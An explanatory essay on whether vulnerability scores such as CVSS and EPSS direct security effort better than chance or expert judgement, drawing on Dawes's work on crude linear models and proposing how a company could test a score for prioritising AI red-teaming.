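Allodi and Massacci concluded that fixing a flaw just because it has a high score brings a negligible reduction in risk. They compared the gap of about 3.5 percentage points with the 43% reduction in the risk of death from wearing a seat belt. This seems too harsh. The seat-belt figure is a proportional reduction, and in proportional terms attackers were 72% less likely to use a low-scoring flaw. Impact is also part of the CVSS score, so matching the samples on impact removed some of the score's advantage. The matched comparison measures how much the score adds once impact is known, but the simple count is more relevant to a company deciding whether to follow the score at all.

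The score was much worse at identifying flaws that could wait. In the matched samples, about three-quarters of the flaws that nobody had attacked also scored 6 or more. In the full data, 21% of the attacked flaws scored below 6. The part of CVSS calculated by multiplying ratings was almost useless, because nearly every flaw scored between 8 and 10 on it.

Whether a flaw appeared in an exploit kit, a package of attack tools sold on the black market, was more informative than its score. Attackers had used about 76% of the flaws in these kits. The study's main weakness is that Symantec's records would mostly miss attacks aimed at a single organisation. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014) is the journal version of the study.

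### A score trained on real attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers train a machine-learning model on records of past attacks instead of choosing the weights themselves, and they publish new estimates every day. Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version, which used 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, such as whether anyone had published code for attacking it.

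They judge a method by three percentages. *Effort* is the share of all flaws that the method selects for fixing, *coverage* is the share of attacked flaws that it selects, and *efficiency* is the share of selected flaws that attackers later use. If a method selects 100 flaws, attackers use 200, and 40 flaws are in both groups, coverage is 20% and efficiency is 40%.

Jacobs and colleagues compared scores from 1 December 2022 with attacks over the following 30 days. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the attacked flaws, but that was 58% of all published flaws. Prioritising by EPSS would have reached the same coverage by fixing 7.3%. A much simpler rule was to fix only the flaws that had a module in Metasploit, a popular attack tool. This would have covered 15% of the attacked flaws by fixing about 1% of all published flaws, and 60.5% of the flaws it selected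 were attacked.

The fifth and current version of EPSS was released on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that this version scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks attacked flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Empirical Security builds the model and sells support for it, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

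Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, provide one for the fourth version. They selected the top 5% of newly published flaws by CVSS and by EPSS, using only the scores available 30 days after publication. They counted how many of the selected flaws were added to the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities within the next 180 days. In the 2025 group, each method selected 1,919 of 38,368 flaws, and 40 flaws were later added to the list.

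| Test | Share of flaws chosen | Coverage with CVSS | Coverage with EPSS | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, December 2022 | 15% | 33.5% | 90.4% | 15% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, flaws from March to December 2025 | 5% | 5 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, flaws from early 2026 | 5% | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 | About 0.6 of 11 |

CVSS did at least twice as well as chance in every test. EPSS did much better than CVSS in the first two tests, and the third is too small to show which is better. But in each of Martinuz and Ceravolo's groups, more than half of the flaws that later joined the list were in neither selection.

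A tie-break decided most of the CVSS selections. In the 2025 group, only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, and 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for the remaining 1,678 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places with the flaws published earliest. With a different tie-break, CVSS could have included anywhere from 3 to 9 of the 40 flaws, so its advantage over chance is uncertain. A company with a coarse product score should likewise decide in advance how to break ties, because the tie-break may affect the allocation more than the score does.

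Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. Fewer than 20% of the flaws they studied on the government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities had ever had an EPSS probability above 50% before they were added. This is a good reason not to wait for a high probability before acting, but it is weaker evidence against using EPSS to rank flaws, since a low probability can still be high compared with the rest. Martinuz and Ceravolo mention a flaw that had a probability of only 3.5% a week after publication, which still put it in the top 5%, and that was later added to the government's list.

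Koscinski and colleagues also compared four scoring systems, including CVSS and EPSS, on 600 Microsoft flaws. The systems agreed on a flaw's category about as often as they would by chance. When rankings conflict, at most one can be right about what to do first, so careful design by experts is little evidence that a score works.

### What carries over to AI systems

The comparison gives some support to crude scores. CVSS directed effort better than random choice, even though it was not designed to predict attacks. A multiplicative score for AI systems might do the same if its factors are relevant.

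The success of EPSS is harder to copy because it depends on detected attacks as labels, and AI failures mostly lack such labels. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* mentions evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month. Thousands of organisations run the same software, and sensors around the world can recognise an attack on a known flaw. But a company's payments agent runs in one place. If it misleads a customer, there may be no attacker to detect, and no sensor will recognise the bad answer as a failure.

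Even the software label is incomplete. Jacobs and colleagues count any attempt to exploit a flaw, whether or not it succeeds, and can't count attacks that the sensors have no signature for. The label also doesn't measure harm, so a model trained on it would be of limited use to a company worried about one very expensive failure.

Like the other software scores, EPSS ranks known flaws, whereas a red team looks for unknown ones. The Metasploit result may apply to AI red-teaming better than the rest, since it requires only one relevant fact. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a published attack that works on a system's underlying model.

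None of these studies compared the scores with experienced analysts choosing for themselves. The best evidence on that comparison is much older and comes from psychology.

### Dawes's defence of crude scores

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people can predict many things better with a crude formula than with their own overall judgement. A *proper* linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are fitted to past outcomes. An *improper* one gets its weights some other way, such as by making them all equal.

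In one of Dawes's examples, 80 judges saw ten facts about each of a group of psychology graduate students and predicted the students' first-year grades. The average correlation between a judge's predictions and the real grades was 0.33. An equal-weight sum of the ten facts had a correlation of 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 that a proper model achieved on students it had not been fitted to. Even sums with random weights averaged 0.51, as long as each weight had the right sign.

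Formulas predict better than judges partly because they are consistent, whereas a judge who sees the same facts twice may give different answers. Dawes described researchers who had fitted a formula to each judge's predictions, which kept the judge's approach but removed the day-to-day variation. The formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the grades, well above that of the judges' predictions.

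The other part concerns direction. Dawes thought people are good at choosing relevant facts and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them. If a higher value on any factor always predicts a higher outcome, moderate errors in the weights tend to cancel out, and many different sets of positive weights produce similar rankings.

This defence largely applies to product scores too. The logarithm of a product score is the equal-weight sum of the logarithms of its ratings, and between 1 and 5 a rating and its logarithm are fairly closely correlated. If all five levels are equally likely and the factors are unrelated, the logarithm of the four-factor product has a correlation of 0.97 with the plain sum of the ratings. So where an equal-weight sum would beat unaided experts, ranking by product would usually beat them too.

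Dawes put every factor on a common scale before adding them, so that each varied by about the same amount. A company that multiplies its raw ratings skips this step. If nearly all its systems have an impact of 3 or 4 but their exposure runs from 1 to 5, exposure will largely determine the ranking.

Dawes's judges also saw the same facts as the formula. A tester may know something that isn't on the form, for example that the document assistant's developers disabled a safeguard last week. It would be foolish to ignore that because a formula predicted grades better than judges did. A sensible compromise is to let testers move a system up the queue if they write down the reason.

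### When the defence fails

Equal weights are safest when the factors rise and fall together. Suppose risk depends on two factors, and the right formula gives the first three times the weight of the second. If the factors have a correlation of 0.5, an equal-weight score has a correlation of 0.96 with the right score, so using equal weights hardly matters. If the factors have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the two scores falls to 0.55. Systems that are high on one factor then tend to be low on the other, as with the chatbot and the payments agent, so their ranking depends on the weights.

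Scoring a factor in the wrong direction does more damage. If four uncorrelated factors each have a correlation of 0.3 with harm, their equal-weight sum has a correlation of 0.6. Reversing one factor by mistake lowers this to 0.3, whereas leaving it out would lower it only to 0.52. Change rate could be reversed in this way for a system whose updates remove more flaws than they add. The company would have to check its own results to find out.

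Rare, extreme losses are the hardest case for scores, because Dawes's evidence is about average accuracy, which gives little protection against missing them. One AI system can account for most of a company's expected loss, whereas no student can account for most of a university's grades. Suppose a company's 50 systems have a total expected loss of £10 million, and one system is responsible for £8 million of it. A score that put that system last and ranked all the others perfectly would get 96% of pairs in the right order, but a team that tested the top half of the list would miss at least 80% of the expected loss.

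### How a company could test its own score

A company can't tell whether its scores direct effort better than judgement or chance by counting only the flaws its testers find in the top-scored systems. If testers spend 60 days on the ten highest-scoring systems and find 12 serious flaws, they might have found just as many in 60 days on ten other systems. Researchers could evaluate EPSS because sensors also recorded attacks on low-scored flaws, whereas a red team finds flaws only in the systems it tests.

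Old scores can also seem more predictive than they were if staff raised a system's ratings after a bad test result, because that result helped produce the high score. The company should therefore record and date every score before testing begins, and not change those records afterwards.

It should then reserve a fixed share of tester-days, perhaps 20%, for systems drawn at random. These can be the same random tests that stop attackers from assuming low-ranked systems are untested. A simple draw could produce very few high scorers, so it is better to divide the portfolio into score bands and draw the same number from each. Every system drawn gets a standard test of, say, three days. Where possible, the testers shouldn't know its score, since they may try harder on a system they expect to be bad.

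Someone who also doesn't know the scores then rates the severity of each finding. The weights should reflect rough costs, such as 1 point for a £1,000 flaw, 10 for a £10,000 flaw and 100 for a £100,000 flaw. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 would bring the ordinal problem back into the test. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an AI flaw that nobody can fully fix as a class of vulnerabilities, and each specific implementation as a separate vulnerability. The company should decide beforehand whether to count classes or individual vulnerabilities, because otherwise ten versions of one trick could make a system look ten times as bad.

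The result is the number of severity points per tester-day in each band. If the top band yields clearly more, the score is directing effort better than chance. If it doesn't, the score may still measure risk correctly, because earlier testing may already have removed the easy flaws from the top-ranked systems. But another tester-day there would still achieve no more than one elsewhere, and that is what matters for allocating effort. Recording how many days each system has already been tested would help to show whether earlier testing explains the result or the score measures risk poorly.

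For a rough sample size, suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of systems it needs in each of two bands is about

**7.84 × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ (m₁ − m₂)²**

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the average results in the two bands and *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard deviations. For a yes-or-no result with probability *p*, *s*² is *p*(1 − *p*). The figures below are invented.

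| Result compared | Bottom band | Top band | Systems needed in each band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per tester-day, standard deviation equal to the average | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| Points per tester-day, standard deviation three times the average | 1 | 2 | 353 |
| Share of systems with a serious flaw found | 20% | 40% | 79 |
| Share of systems with a serious flaw found | 10% | 50% | 17 |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, because a single 100-point finding can outweigh dozens of small ones. Severity-weighted findings are the right measure of what testing achieves, but few companies could test 706 systems. Most would do better to use the share of systems with a serious flaw as their main result and report the severity-weighted points beside it.

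The 79 systems per band in the third row would need 474 tester-days. A team with 2,000 tester-days a year could finish in about 14 months by using 20% of its time. At the same share, a company with 30 tester-days a quarter would need almost 20 years. It could roughly halve that time by counting the first three days of its ordinary exercises on top-band systems, if those days follow the same plan as the random tests. With that saving, it would need 51 reserved days, or about two years, to test for the large difference in the last row. A company with three systems could run the test only by pooling results with others that use the same score.

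Reserving 20% of the testing time for random tests would lose only 10% of the findings if those tests found half as much per day as the tests they replaced.

The same tests can also compare the score with judgement. Before testing starts, a few experienced testers rank the drawn systems without seeing the scores. The company later checks which ranking placed the systems with serious flaws higher. It can also check rankings based on impact alone, or on the sum of the ratings, without more testing. Only the systems that two methods rank differently can show which method is better. If the testers and the score mostly agree, the company will need many more tests to find out which is better, but the choice between them will also matter less.
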